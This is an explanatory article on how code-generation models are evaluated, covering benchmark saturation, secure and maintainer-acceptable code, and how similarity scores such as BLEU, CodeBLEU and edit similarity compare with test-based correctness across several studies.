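HumanEval can still be used to identify poor models, but it can't rank good ones because the top score is so close to the maximum. Wizwand, a site that collects published results, lists best scores of 98.17% on HumanEval and 95.12% on HumanEval+, or 161 and 156 of the 164 problems. The best HumanEval score leaves only three problems unsolved, and one lucky sample moves a model's score by 0.6 points.

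Regularly adding new problems doesn't always help a benchmark separate the top models. LiveCodeBench adds them to test models on problems newer than their training data, but *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) found that its top models scored within 3.9 points of each other, about half the uncertainty in comparing them.

Transcripts of correct solutions may hold information that scores don't. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that these transcripts helped predict how models would do on harder tasks, even when the models' scores on the solved tasks no longer differed. Its prediction methods were not reliable for new models that worked differently, which is a serious weakness for assessing new models.

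### Working code that is unsafe

Code can pass all its functional tests and still be open to attack. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, 2026) measured this on CWEval, a set of 119 tasks in five programming languages, each with separate tests for function and security. One task asks for JavaScript code that stores a user's text in the header of a web response. Qwen3-Coder-30B wrote code that worked on ordinary text but didn't check for line breaks, so an attacker could insert extra header lines. All five of its attempts had this flaw.

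The table gives pass@1 scores for a request that doesn't mention security. In the last column, a program counts as correct only if it passes both sets of tests.

| Model | Function | Security | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84.7% | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 76.5% | 58.0% | 54.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 74.1% | 54.8% | 53.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 70.9% | 52.3% | 49.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 70.4% | 51.6% | 48.6% |

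Across the four open models, 29.2% of working programs were insecure, compared with about 4% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. CWEval's tasks are built around known weaknesses, so these rates would probably be lower in everyday code.

The models rank in the same order in the first and last columns. *Beyond Pass@k*, by Jiang and colleagues, also found that counting only secure programs changed no ranking, though it compared just three agents and used a lenient scanner that searched for seven risky patterns. So the functional score may be good enough for choosing between models but a poor measure of how safe their code is.

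A passing score is less reliable for choosing between ways of using a model. Al Mamun and Uddin gave Gemma-4-26B descriptions of relevant security weaknesses and, separately, had a second agent review its code. Review led to more working code (78.0% against 71.3%), but the descriptions led to more code that both worked and was secure (67.6% against 64.2%). A security score alone would also mislead. Given those descriptions, Qwen3-Coder-30B checked for line breaks in the header task, but in most attempts it also rejected valid language settings.

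### Working code that maintainers would refuse

Maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, look for more than passing tests. METR asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 fixes written by AI and 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted, without telling them who had written each one. They approved only 68% of the human fixes, so METR divided the AI results by that figure to allow for differences in judgement.

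After that adjustment, they would still have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. Some complaints were about style or wordy code, but others were about functional failures that better tests could have caught: the fix broke something else or didn't solve the issue.

The models in METR's study had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer can usually revise a rejected change. For this reason, METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the rejection rate may be quite different now.

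Newer benchmarks are designed to include maintainers' standards in the score. For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), open-source maintainers wrote criteria for whether they would accept a change, and a solution that fails an essential criterion gets zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The benchmark also separates models better than version 1.1 did. The scores of the six models Cognition compares span 21.6 points, up from 7.6 on the earlier version. Cognition sells a coding agent, so independent results would be useful.

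### Better tests, or back to comparing text?

The errors discussed above call for better tests, not a return to comparing code with a reference. The Django fix without `str()` is almost identical to the reference, so it would get a high similarity score. The pyreverse fix would lose points for using a different function name, which is also why it failed the tests. Any other correct solution written differently from the reference would lose points too. Contamination is no reason to return to reference comparison either, since a model that reproduces the reference from memory gets a perfect exact match.

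Improving tests is also affordable when the code runs and a trusted reference can supply the expected results. Yu and colleagues spent about $5 for each task whose tests they managed to strengthen. Mutation testing can show where tests have gaps, and RepoMasterEval, a code completion benchmark, used it to decide where to add tests. People still need to check the added tests, as the 53 overly narrow suites in SWE-ABS show.

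Better tests don't fix every fault. A leaked task has to be replaced, and an agent that can look up the answer has to be run in a sealed environment. Whether code is easy to maintain is partly a judgement for reviewers. Better tests also don't help when the surrounding project won't run or nobody has said what the missing code should do. This is common in code completion, where developers may even find failing code useful. In those cases, comparing the text with what a human wrote may be the only easy measurement.

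## How do similarity scores compare two pieces of code?

A similarity score compares the model's output (the candidate) with the reference solution and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1.

Suppose a function `add(a, b)` should return the sum of two numbers, and the reference is `return a + b`. One model incorrectly writes `return a - b`, while another writes `return sum((a, b))`, which is correct.

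| Score | `return a - b` (wrong) | `return sum((a, b))` (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Edit similarity | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four tokens | 0 | 0 |
| BLEU, runs of up to two tokens | 0.50 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| chrF | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.72 | 0.38 |

None of these scores ranks the correct line higher. The first two treat code as plain text, and CodeBLEU fails here even though it uses the grammar of the programming language.

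### Exact match and edit similarity

Exact match is 1 if the candidate is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise, so its average over a dataset is the share of references that the model reproduced. A candidate that is almost identical to the reference scores 0, the same as a nonsensical one.

Edit similarity gives partial credit:

edit similarity = 1 − lev(candidate, reference) / length of the longer text

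Here lev is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Changing `+` to `-` takes one substitution in a line of 12 characters, so the wrong line scores 1 − 1/12 = 0.92. Turning the reference into `return sum((a, b))` takes nine edits: five to insert `sum((`, two to replace the space and plus sign with a comma, and two to add the closing brackets. The longer line has 18 characters, so the score is 1 − 9/18 = 0.50.

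*Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2022) treats edit similarity as an estimate of the effort a programmer saves. As such an estimate, 0.92 is reasonable for a line one keystroke from being right, but 0.50 is still too low for the `sum` line, which needs no changes.

Average exact-match and edit-similarity scores are easier to interpret together. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RepoCoder*, tested GPT-3.5-Turbo on short completions from real Python projects. In one test set, when the model was given only the current file, it matched the reference exactly in 40.56% of tasks and had an average edit similarity of 65.06%. Since every exact match scores 100%, the other completions must have averaged about 41%. When the model also received related code from elsewhere in the project, the two scores rose to 55.31%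 and 74.38%. The inexact completions still averaged only about 43%, so nearly all of the gain in edit similarity came from extra exact matches.

### BLEU and its relatives

The short runs that BLEU compares are called n-grams, where n is the length in tokens. For this purpose a token is usually a name, a number or a symbol, so `return a + b` has four. Its designers, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*, start with a precision for each n:

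pₙ = candidate n-grams that also occur in the reference / all candidate n-grams

The numerator is "clipped", meaning that a repeated n-gram counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. If the reference contains `return` once, the candidate `return return return return` has a p₁ of 1/4 instead of the 4/4 it would have without clipping.

Precision alone would also reward very short candidates. Every n-gram in `return a` occurs in the reference, although half the line is missing. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty (BP), which depends on the candidate's length c and the reference's length r:

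BP = 1 if c > r, otherwise e^(1 − r/c)

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For `return a`, c is 2 and r is 4, so the penalty is e⁻¹, or 0.37.

The formula works badly on a single short line. In `return a - b`, three of the four tokens match and one of the three pairs does, but no run of three or four matches, so the product is zero. Papineni and colleagues avoid most such zeros by adding up the counts over the whole test set before dividing. People who score lines one at a time often add a small amount to the zero counts or stop at shorter runs, and the score depends on which method they use. With runs of up to two tokens, the wrong line, `return a - b`, scores √(3/4 × 1/3) = 0.50. The `sum` line scores 0 because it has no matching pairs, although three of its nine tokens match. A two-token line has no runs of four, so some implementations give even a perfect copy of it a score of zero.

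ROUGE-L comes from *ROUGE* (Lin, 2004), a package for scoring summaries. It uses the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Both candidates share `return`, `a` and `b` with the reference, so each recovers three of the reference's four tokens. The wrong line scores higher in the table only because the ROUGE-L score there also includes precision, the fraction of a candidate's tokens that belong to the shared sequence. Precision is 3/4 for the wrong line and 3/9 for the correct one.

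chrF works with characters instead of tokens. As Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, describe it, the score averages precision and recall over runs of one to six characters, then combines the two averages. (The table uses common settings, which ignore spaces and give recall more weight.) A slightly different name, such as `user_id` for `userid`, earns partial credit under chrF but none under BLEU, unless the tokeniser splits names into parts.

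All of these scores can miss a change of meaning when the tokens stay the same. *BLEU it All Away!* (Applis, 2022) compares `return (a + b) == (b - a);` with a version that swaps the plus and minus signs, and reports a nearly perfect BLEU. This holds for single tokens, where the score is exactly 1. But the usual BLEU, which also compares runs of up to four tokens, is only about 0.50 if every bracket and operator counts as a token, so the longer runs partly detect the swap.

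N-grams that are common in a language, such as `) {` or `i = 0`, also raise the similarity scores of unrelated programs. Applis cites a finding that two randomly chosen pieces of Java have a BLEU of about 40%, compared with about 20% for English literature. *CrystalBLEU* (Eghbali and Pradel, 2022) addresses this by counting the n-grams in a large body of code and removing the k most common from both the numerator and denominator of each precision. If these included `return`, the comma and both brackets, the share of matching tokens would go from 3/4 to 2/3 for the wrong line and from 3/9 to 2/3 for the correct one. That removes the penalty for extra brackets, but the correct line still has no matching pairs.

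A CrystalBLEU score depends on k, the number of common n-grams removed, and on the code used to count them. CrystalBLEU scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) follows the designers' recommendation of 500, from a suggested range of 100 to 1,000 for Java and C++, while *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) removes only 50.

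Eghbali and Pradel report that their score, CrystalBLEU, separates similar from dissimilar code 1.9 to 4.5 times as well as earlier scores. They measure separation by dividing the average score for pairs of equivalent programs by the average for pairs of different ones. Raising every score to a high power greatly inflates this ratio without changing the ranking of pairs. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2023) did this in *CodeBERTScore* to get a ratio of 10,000 on data where CrystalBLEU had 5.96.

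### Adding syntax and data flow

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, combine BLEU with three other measures:

CodeBLEU = α × BLEU + β × weighted BLEU + γ × syntax match + δ × data-flow match

The weighted BLEU compares only single tokens and gives the language's keywords, such as `return` and `int`, five times the weight of other tokens.

The syntax match uses an abstract syntax tree, which shows how the parts of a program nest inside one another. In `return a + b`, a return statement contains an addition, which contains two names. The syntax match is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. Ren and colleagues first remove the tree's leaves, which hold the names, so that naming doesn't affect the match.

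The data-flow match records where each variable in the reference code gets its value, and gives the share of those links that also appear in the candidate. It replaces variable names with numbers, so only the links affect the score.

CodeBLEU's syntax and data-flow matches are useful for renamed variables. In one of Ren and colleagues' examples, the candidate differs from the reference only in calling a variable `c` instead of `d`. Its BLEU score is 75.71 out of 100, but its syntax and data-flow matches are both 100, which raises CodeBLEU to 88.04. The data-flow match can also expose a wrong variable. In another example, a function that should return the mean of an array returns `x` instead of `y`. BLEU is 95.47 and the syntax match is 100, so only the data-flow match reveals the mistake.

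CodeBLEU doesn't fix the problem in the `a + b` example. Ren and colleagues discard the leaves of the syntax tree, and the parser they use puts the operator in a leaf, so addition and subtraction have the same tree. The data flow is also the same, since `a` and `b` come from the function's parameters in both cases. The wrong line therefore gets full marks for both syntax and data flow. Keyword weighting also raises its share of matching tokens from 3/4 to 7/8, because the matching `return` now counts five times. The `sum` line gets full marks for data flow but has no matching subtrees.

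With all four weights at 0.25, the wrong line scores 0.72 and the correct one 0.38. Ren and colleagues recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which agreed best overall with human graders among the settings they tried. In this example, those weights widen the gap, giving the wrong line 0.89 and the correct one 0.45.

The same weakness affects calls to library functions, a very common kind of completion. Function names are also leaves, so `min(a, b)` and `max(a, b)` are identical under both the syntax match and the data-flow match. Only the two token-based parts can distinguish them.

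CodeBLEU also needs a parser for each language, and Zhou and colleagues point out that an incomplete suggestion may not parse. Some incomplete code can still be compared, though. One of Ren and colleagues' candidates lacks its final brace but still matches 13 of the reference's 21 subtrees. Evtikhiev and Sokolov explain that another score, RUBY, compares graphs of how the program's parts depend on each other, or syntax trees if it can't build the graphs, or tokens if it can't build the trees either. The drawback is that two candidates for the same task may be scored by different methods.

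### Comparing tokens by likeness

CodeBERTScore can match tokens that are similar but not identical. CodeBERT, a neural network trained on code, turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token and the text around it. The score compares two embeddings by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Zhou and colleagues feed the candidate and the reference to the network separately, each with the task description in front if there is one. They then discard the description's embeddings and those of punctuation, but keep arithmetic operators. Precision (P) is the average, over the candidate's tokens, of each token's highest similarity to any token in the reference. Recall (R) is the same average over the reference's tokens. The final score is either of these combinations:

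F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F3 = 10PR / (9P + R)

F3 gives recall more weight, so missing code lowers the score more than extra code does. The score also gives `math.sqrt(x)` credit for resembling `x ** 0.5`, although the two share little text.

Code that CodeBERTScore rates as similar can still behave differently. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the reference is `shutil.rmtree(folder)`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. CodeBERTScore ranks `os.remove(folder)` above the fragment `(folder)`, which is sensible, but `os.remove` deletes only files and raises an error when given a folder. Similarly, plus and minus signs appear in much the same places, so their embeddings are probably close, and keeping operators in the calculation may not lower the score of `return a - b` by much.

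### Choices that change the score

The name of a score doesn't settle how to compute it. Each of these outputs is correct, but all three have a lower edit similarity than `return a - b`:

| Output | Difference from the reference | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|
| `return a+b` | No spaces around the plus sign | 0.83 |
| `return a + b  # add the two` | A comment | 0.44 |
| `return a + b`, then `print(add(1, 2))` on a new line | The model kept writing | 0.41 |

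*CodeEditor* (2022) compares tokens instead of characters for both exact match and edit distance, so spacing between tokens no longer matters. Comparing tokens also changes the size of the penalties. The wrong operator is one token in four, so the wrong line's edit similarity is 0.75 instead of 0.92, while the `sum` line's falls from 0.50 to 0.33. Replacing a long variable name counts as one edit instead of perhaps twenty.

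A tokeniser that splits only at spaces brings the problem back, because it treats `a+b` as a single token. *CFCEval* (2025) found that missing spaces could turn a whole line into one token, and changed its tokeniser to separate names, keywords and operators. An evaluator can ignore spaces around a plus sign, but not the indentation at the start of a line of Python, which can change what the program does.

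It is best to remove comments from both texts before comparing them, unless the task is to write comments. Zhang and colleagues avoid comment lines when choosing which lines to delete, and accept only lines of at least five tokens, so `return a + b`, which has four by a simple count, would be too short.

The third output in the table needs a rule for where to stop. For a single line, the evaluator can cut the output at the first line break. Longer gaps are harder. The evaluator can simply cut the output to the same number of lines as the reference, but this uses information that an editor wouldn't have and hides a model's tendency to write too much. A length limit alone isn't enough. Zhang and colleagues allow 100 tokens for a line or function call, far more than most lines need.

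The evaluator also has to decide how much surrounding text to include. If the comparison also covers the header `def add(a, b):` and the indentation, the wrong answer's score rises from 0.92 to 0.97 and the correct one's from 0.50 to 0.76, although neither model wrote the added text. Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025), in *Excision Score*, show that as the unchanged text grows, edit similarity, BLEU, ROUGE and chrF all approach 1, however bad the edit is. They cite a text-editing benchmark where copying the input unchanged had a ROUGE score of 77.4. Their score lines up the original, the reference and the candidate, removes what all three share, and compares the rest. For ordinary completion, leaving the given code out of the comparison is enough.

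Even with all these choices fixed, numbers from different scores aren't interchangeable. Naik ran GPT-4 on HumanEval and scored the same answers in several ways, with averages of 0.055 on exact match, 0.107 on CrystalBLEU, 0.325 on BLEU, 0.499 on edit similarity and 0.857 on CodeBERTScore's F1.

### One reference, many correct answers

All these scores rely on the assumption that good code resembles the reference. BLEU was designed for several references per sentence, since translators choose different words. It counts each n-gram up to the largest number of times it occurs in any one reference, and bases the brevity penalty on the reference closest in length. Other scores can take the best result over the references. If `return sum((a, b))` were a second reference, the correct answer would score 1 on exact match.

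Completion datasets rarely have a second reference, because the file that supplied the first has only one version. Writing more references helps only up to a point. Gruzinov and colleagues give the example of adding a sorting function. The references could include several algorithms, but each version of the function could also go in many places in the file, and listing every combination is impractical.

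The assumption is reasonable with a single reference when little code is left to write. If a developer has typed `return a +` inside `add(a, b)`, almost any competent programmer would finish with `b`. If the line contains only `return`, the `sum` version is also possible. If only the function's header is written, the code could use extra variables, check its inputs or call another function.

Even the required behaviour of a whole function may depend on the program that calls it. *Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a function called `fetch_user_config`. In one program it only has to read a user's settings from a file. In another, the calling code builds a web page, so the function also has to fill in a language and a list of features and handle a missing file. The header is the same in both, and either version would score badly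 if the other were the reference. Zhang and colleagues sensibly use exact match and edit similarity for single lines and function calls, but run unit tests for function bodies.

Dibia and colleagues expect correct solutions that look very different from the reference to be fairly uncommon. They argue that programmers prefer conventional, familiar code because it is easier to understand and maintain. Models learn from that code, so their solutions should tend to use the same idioms as the reference. The researchers acknowledge, though, that the same algorithm can be written with a loop or with a function that calls itself, and the two versions may share few tokens.

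They present this as an intuition, and its strength seems to depend on how much code the model has to write. In the RepoCoder test, GPT-3.5-Turbo exactly reproduced more than half of the short completions when it had code from the rest of the project, even though the projects were newer than its training data. In Naik's test, GPT-4 solved 66.5% of the HumanEval problems but exactly matched the reference solution in only 5.5%, so at most one in twelve of its correct functions was identical to the human one. Exact match is a strict test, since a different comment is enough to fail it, but an average edit similarity of 0.499 also suggests that whole functions vary a lot.

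Even if programmers and models all converged on `return a + b`, so that correct answers no longer lost points for being different, the incorrect `return a - b` would still score 0.92.

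## Does a higher similarity score mean the code works?

An example such as `return a - b` shows that a similarity score can favour wrong code, but not how often this happens. To find out, researchers test programs by running them, score the same programs against a reference, and check how well the two results agree.

A similarity score can be poor at sorting working programs above broken ones and still be fairly good at ranking models by how much working code they write. Sorting programs matters to a developer with ten candidates for one task, while ranking models matters to a researcher comparing ten of them.

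### Sorting programs

As part of their work on HumanEval, Chen and colleagues ran an early test of whether BLEU scores can separate correct programs from incorrect ones. They sampled programs from the 12-billion-parameter Codex at a temperature of 0.8 and plotted the BLEU scores of correct and incorrect programs for four randomly chosen problems. The two groups overlapped heavily, and incorrect programs often scored higher than correct ones. The researchers didn't quantify the overlap, though, and four problems are too few to say how large it usually is.

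Zhou and colleagues did put numbers on it when they introduced CodeBERTScore, which compares tokens by their embeddings. They took a later Codex model's answers to HumanEval in four programming languages and checked how each score ordered pairs of programs written for the same problem. Their main measure was Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / (pairs in either order)

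A pair has a right order only if one program passes the tests and the other fails. The share of pairs in the right order is therefore (1 + τ)/2, and guessing would give 50%. Converted in this way, their results are:

| Score | Python | Java | C++ | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERTScore | 71% | 78% | 66% | 66% |
| METEOR | 71% | 78% | 65% | 66% |
| chrF | 70% | 77% | 66% | 65% |
| CodeBLEU | 68% | 75% | 59% | 63% |
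| BLEU | 70% | 74% | 56% | 62% |
| CrystalBLEU | 70% | 74% | 52% | 56% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that CodeBERTScore correlates better with correctness than all earlier scores. It does on average across the four languages, but its lead is tiny over METEOR, a machine translation score that matches single tokens and gives less credit when the matches are scattered. METEOR is slightly ahead in Java and JavaScript. Zhou and colleagues also tuned CodeBERTScore by choosing which layer of the network to use for each language, which could account for such a small difference. Even the best score ranks the failing program first in a fifth to a third of pairs.

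Naik tested the claim on ten models, including GPT-4, with 164 problems from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP. The correlation between CodeBERTScore and passing the tests was only 0.162. Plain edit similarity did slightly better, at 0.186.

A correlation of 0.162 means the score accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether programs pass. Naik's reported pass rates and spread of scores imply that working programs scored only about 0.04 higher on average than failing ones, while the standard deviation of the scores was 0.13. Changes that don't affect what a program does can shift its score almost as much. When Naik replaced the variable names in the models' programs with generic ones, the average CodeBERTScore fell from 0.879 to 0.847.

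The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Zhou and colleagues compared programs only within a problem, whereas Naik pooled all the problems. Some references are harder to match than others, so a correct answer to one problem can easily score lower than a wrong answer to another. A CodeBERTScore of 0.85 is therefore weak evidence on its own that the code works, even if the score is of some use for choosing between two answers to the same problem.

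Naik also reports a much stronger correlation, a τ of 0.72, between CodeBERTScore and "editing effort", and suggests that the score could measure how much work a programmer would need to do. Naik calculated effort as the edit similarity between the model's program and the reference, without having programmers edit any code. CodeBERTScore compares the same two texts, so the correlation mostly shows that two ways of comparing them agree. To learn whether either measure predicts effort, researchers would have to watch programmers work or ask them, as Dibia and colleagues did when they collected programmers' ratings.

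A strict cutoff doesn't make similarity scores a reliable way to select working code either. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) tests whether edit similarity can identify functions that behave alike when run. At a cutoff that let through only 1% of the functions that behaved differently, it identified between 14% and 27% of those that behaved alike, depending on the programming language. Selecting code with such a cutoff would therefore reject most of the code that works.

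### Ranking models

Suppose that working programs have an average similarity of 0.50 and failing ones 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in both groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a working program scores higher than a failing one only about 64% of the time. Averaging over many problems can make this weak signal useful.

If one model solves 30% of problems and another solves 60%, their expected average similarity scores are 0.43 and 0.46. With 164 problems, the better model has the higher average about 91% of the time, and with 1,000 problems it almost always does.

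This relies on both models having the same average score for working code and the same average score for failing code. If the better model has an unusual style that lowers its score by 0.05 on every program, its average drops to 0.41 and it ranks second. Testing on more problems then only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

In Naik's results on HumanEval, the model with the higher edit similarity usually, but not always, solves more problems. GPT-4 has the highest edit similarity (0.499) and the highest pass rate (66.5%). The ten models form 45 pairs, and in 41 of them the model that solves more problems also has the higher edit similarity. One pair is tied, and in the other three the model that solves more problems has the lower edit similarity.

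One of those three errors is very large. CodeLLaMA-13B has a higher edit similarity than StarChat2-15B (0.221 against 0.191), but it solved 1.8% of the problems, while StarChat2 solved 36.6%. The 1.8% is suspiciously low, because Codex solved 28.8% in 2021 with a similar number of parameters. A formatting problem may have broken CodeLLaMA's answers. Even so, a researcher who looked only at edit similarity would have chosen the model that solved far fewer problems.

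On MBPP, 37 of the 45 pairs are in the right order, and GPT-4 no longer comes first. CodeQwen1.5-7B has a higher edit similarity than GPT-4 (0.474 against 0.458), although it solved fewer of the problems (61.9% against 80.2%).

In *Out of the BLEU*, Evtikhiev and colleagues asked how large a gap in scores has to be before people would agree that one model is better. They used human grades instead of unit tests, on two datasets:

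- **CoNaLa** pairs questions from the programming site Stack Overflow with Python answers, most of them one line long. Sixteen programmers graded the answers of five models to 472 questions, from 0 for irrelevant code to 4 for code that solves the problem. Each answer received about 4.5 grades on average.
- **Hearthstone** asks for Python classes that describe cards in a computer game. Four graders judged every answer from two models on 66 cards.

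Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so the researchers created artificial models. They took a real model's answers and replaced up to 30% of the worst ones with the best answers from other models, or did the reverse. This gave them 81 models for CoNaLa and 29 for Hearthstone, including the real ones. To test whether a difference between two models was due to luck, they redrew the set of problems at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and checked how consistently the same model won.

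They conclude that a model must score at least five points out of 100 higher than another on CoNaLa, or at least two points higher on Hearthstone, to be 95% sure that people would prefer it. But five points isn't enough for every score. The next table covers pairs of CoNaLa models with a statistically significant gap in scores, and gives the percentage of pairs for which the graders didn't agree that the higher-scoring model was better.

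| Score | Gap of 2–5 points | Gap of 5–10 points | Gap of 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 16.2% | 2.8% | 0% |
| ROUGE-L | 12.0% | 3.7% | 0% |
| RUBY | 21.0% | 4.7% | 0% |
| CodeBLEU | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% |
| METEOR | 14.8% | 9.3% | 0% |
| BLEU | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.6% |

Only chrF, ROUGE-L and RUBY met the 95% standard for gaps of five to ten points. BLEU, the usual choice at the time, needed a gap of about ten points. On Hearthstone, BLEU didn't meet the standard even for gaps of four points or more, where its ranking differed from the graders' in 27.3% of pairs. CodeBLEU and RUBY, though designed for code, were no better overall than scores borrowed from translation.

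Equal scores are even less informative. Codex and the best version of tranX, an older model, had almost the same BLEU scores on CoNaLa (33.04 and 33.14), but their average grades, converted to a scale of 100, were 59.85 and 40.10. Graders could distinguish 85.5% of all the model pairs that had indistinguishable BLEU scores.

Evtikhiev and colleagues suggest one reason this might happen. For a question about joining a list of strings, the useless answer `set(['a','b','b'])` has a BLEU score of 48.09. A model that always writes useless answers with that score would average about the same as one that writes perfect code half the time and scores zero otherwise.

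The five-point and two-point figures are rough guides for these datasets, since the artificial models reuse answers from a few real ones. The grades measure helpfulness, so code that still needs a small fix can earn a 3. The researchers didn't test how well the scores sort individual answers, because earlier work had recommended at least 15 grades per answer for that.

### Newer models and longer programs

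Almost all of the models in these comparisons date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the programs are short. Three studies from 2026 provide newer evidence.

In *Beyond BLEU*, Näumann, Keidel and colleagues (2026) examined whether similarity scores can sort working code from broken code, using a stricter check than ordinary unit tests. They generated 1,024 random C programs and compiled them into machine code. A 13-billion-parameter model from Meta then translated the machine code back into a higher-level form, which they compiled again. Each program calculates a checksum, a number that depends on its intermediate results, so a changed checksum reveals a mistake in the translation. This check largely rules out the possibility that weak tests let wrong programs through and hid a real link between similarity and correctness.

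For programs compiled without optimisation, correct and incorrect translations had the same average BLEU, 0.77. With heavy optimisation, correct translations averaged 0.60 and incorrect ones 0.57. CodeBLEU did best on the optimised programs, with averages of 0.80 and 0.75 and a correlation of 0.35, but its correlation for the unoptimised ones was −0.05. The study tested a single specialised model on random programs that no person would write, so the exact figures may not hold for everyday code.

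*CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 115 problems that call for complete Java programs in which several threads, or strands of execution, run at once. Such programs can work on one run and freeze on the next, depending on the order in which the threads' steps run. The researchers therefore used a model checker, a tool that works through the possible orders within set limits and looks for crashes, deadlocks and conflicting access to data.

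The median CodeBLEU of correct programs was 0.536, and many incorrect programs scored higher. CodeBLEU also ranked some models in the wrong order. Zephyr-7B scored higher than Llama 3.3 70B (0.531 against 0.514), although it solved 3.5% of the problems and Llama solved 49.6%. The model checker doesn't confirm that a program does what the task asked, but 106 of the 115 passing programs that the researchers inspected were correct.

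*Contextualized Code Pretraining for Code Generation* (Liu et al.) uses ordinary tests to evaluate models on 263 functions from real Python projects, averaging about 20 lines each. The models received a description of each function and code that calls it. Models with higher similarity scores generally had higher pass rates. However, CallerGen-qwen, a small model trained for the study, had a slightly higher CodeBLEU than GPT-5.2-Codex (41.28 against 41.07) but passed far less often (22.8% against 32.6%).

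CodeBLEU also misranked the same small model on CoderEval, another set of functions from real projects. The model scored lower than CodeGen-350M on CodeBLEU, 27.26 to 29.75, but its code passed 23.7% of the time, compared with only 8.8% for CodeGen-350M.

The published results make it possible to count how often similarity puts two models in the right order:

| Study and test set | Score | Models or set-ups | Pairs in the right order |
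|---|---|---|---|
| Naik, HumanEval | Edit similarity | 10 | 41 of 45 (91%) |
| Naik, MBPP | Edit similarity | 10 | 37 of 45 (82%) |
| Liu and colleagues, project functions | CodeBLEU | 16 | 101 of 120 (84%) |
| Huang and colleagues, concurrent programs | CodeBLEU | 23 | 189 of 251 (75%) |

The older result still holds. Similarity is a weak guide to whether a program works and a moderately good guide to which of two models writes more working code. The percentages in the table overstate how well similarity ranks models, because many of the pairs compare a strong model with a very weak one.

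Choosing between strong models by similarity score is harder. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 89, 78 and 76 of the concurrency problems, but their CodeBLEU scores all lie between 0.574 and 0.579, with Claude slightly ahead of GPT-5. The newest models in these studies are about a year old, and there is little reason to expect similarity scores to work better for newer ones. If two models solve nearly every problem, any difference in their similarity scores comes mostly from style.

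### What a gain in similarity is evidence of

If a model's average edit similarity rises from 0.60 to 0.65, its output has become more like the code that people wrote for that dataset. The model probably also writes working code more often, if the test set is large and nothing else about the comparison has changed. This inference is strongest when the same model is tested with and without some extra information, because its style should stay much the same. It is weaker for models trained differently, such as CallerGen-qwen and GPT-5.2-Codex.

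A gain in similarity score can't be converted into a number of extra working programs. Small gains also need a significance test. Evtikhiev and colleagues used one and found that differences of less than two points were often noise.

Similarity can be useful for comparing programs that all fail their tests. Evtikhiev and colleagues give the example of a request to remove the `None` values from a dictionary `d`. Neither of these answers is right:

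```python
dict((k, v) for k, v in d.items() if v)
list(d.values())
```

Suppose a task is to remove the `None` values from a dictionary, and two answers fail the tests. The first also removes zeros and empty strings, which a programmer could fix by changing `if v` to `if v is not None`. The second removes nothing and returns a list instead of a dictionary. Pass@k gives both answers zero, while a score that gives partial credit can score the first higher, which is a reason to report similarity alongside test results. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) reports both for 1,800 completion tasks, using pass@1 to measure whether the code works and two similarity scores, one of which checks whether the first line matches the reference exactly.

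Exact match supports a stronger conclusion than the other scores. An exact copy of a working reference also works, so the share of correct answers is at least the exact-match rate. This minimum is nearly useless for whole functions, because few of the correct ones are exact copies, but it is much more informative for short completions. In the RepoCoder test, giving GPT-3.5-Turbo related code from the rest of the project raised its exact-match rate to 55%, so at least 55% of its completions were correct if the original code worked.

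The total number of correct completions could still have fallen if enough correct answers that differed from the reference had disappeared. That is unlikely when the gap is a single line or function call with few other ways to fill it. But the studies that compared similarity with test results or grades used one-line answers to questions, whole functions and whole programs, so they provide little direct evidence about the short gaps that an editor fills most often.

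## Why do so many code completion datasets have no tests?

Researchers rarely run tests on the short completions that code editors suggest most often. Most completion datasets consist of real code with pieces removed, and the only reference answer is the removed code.

### Cutting pieces out of public code

*RTL-Repo* (Allam, 2024) presents such a dataset for Verilog, a language engineers use to describe circuits. A program collected public Verilog projects from GitHub, kept those with 4 to 24 Verilog files and a permissive licence, and picked four files from each. It then removed one random line per file, skipping comments and blank lines. The model is given the project's other files and the code above the gap, and has to write the missing line. The 1,361 projects yielded 4,098 items, of which 1,174 are for testing models and the rest for training them. Nobody has to write an answer or a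 test, so adding newer projects takes very little work.

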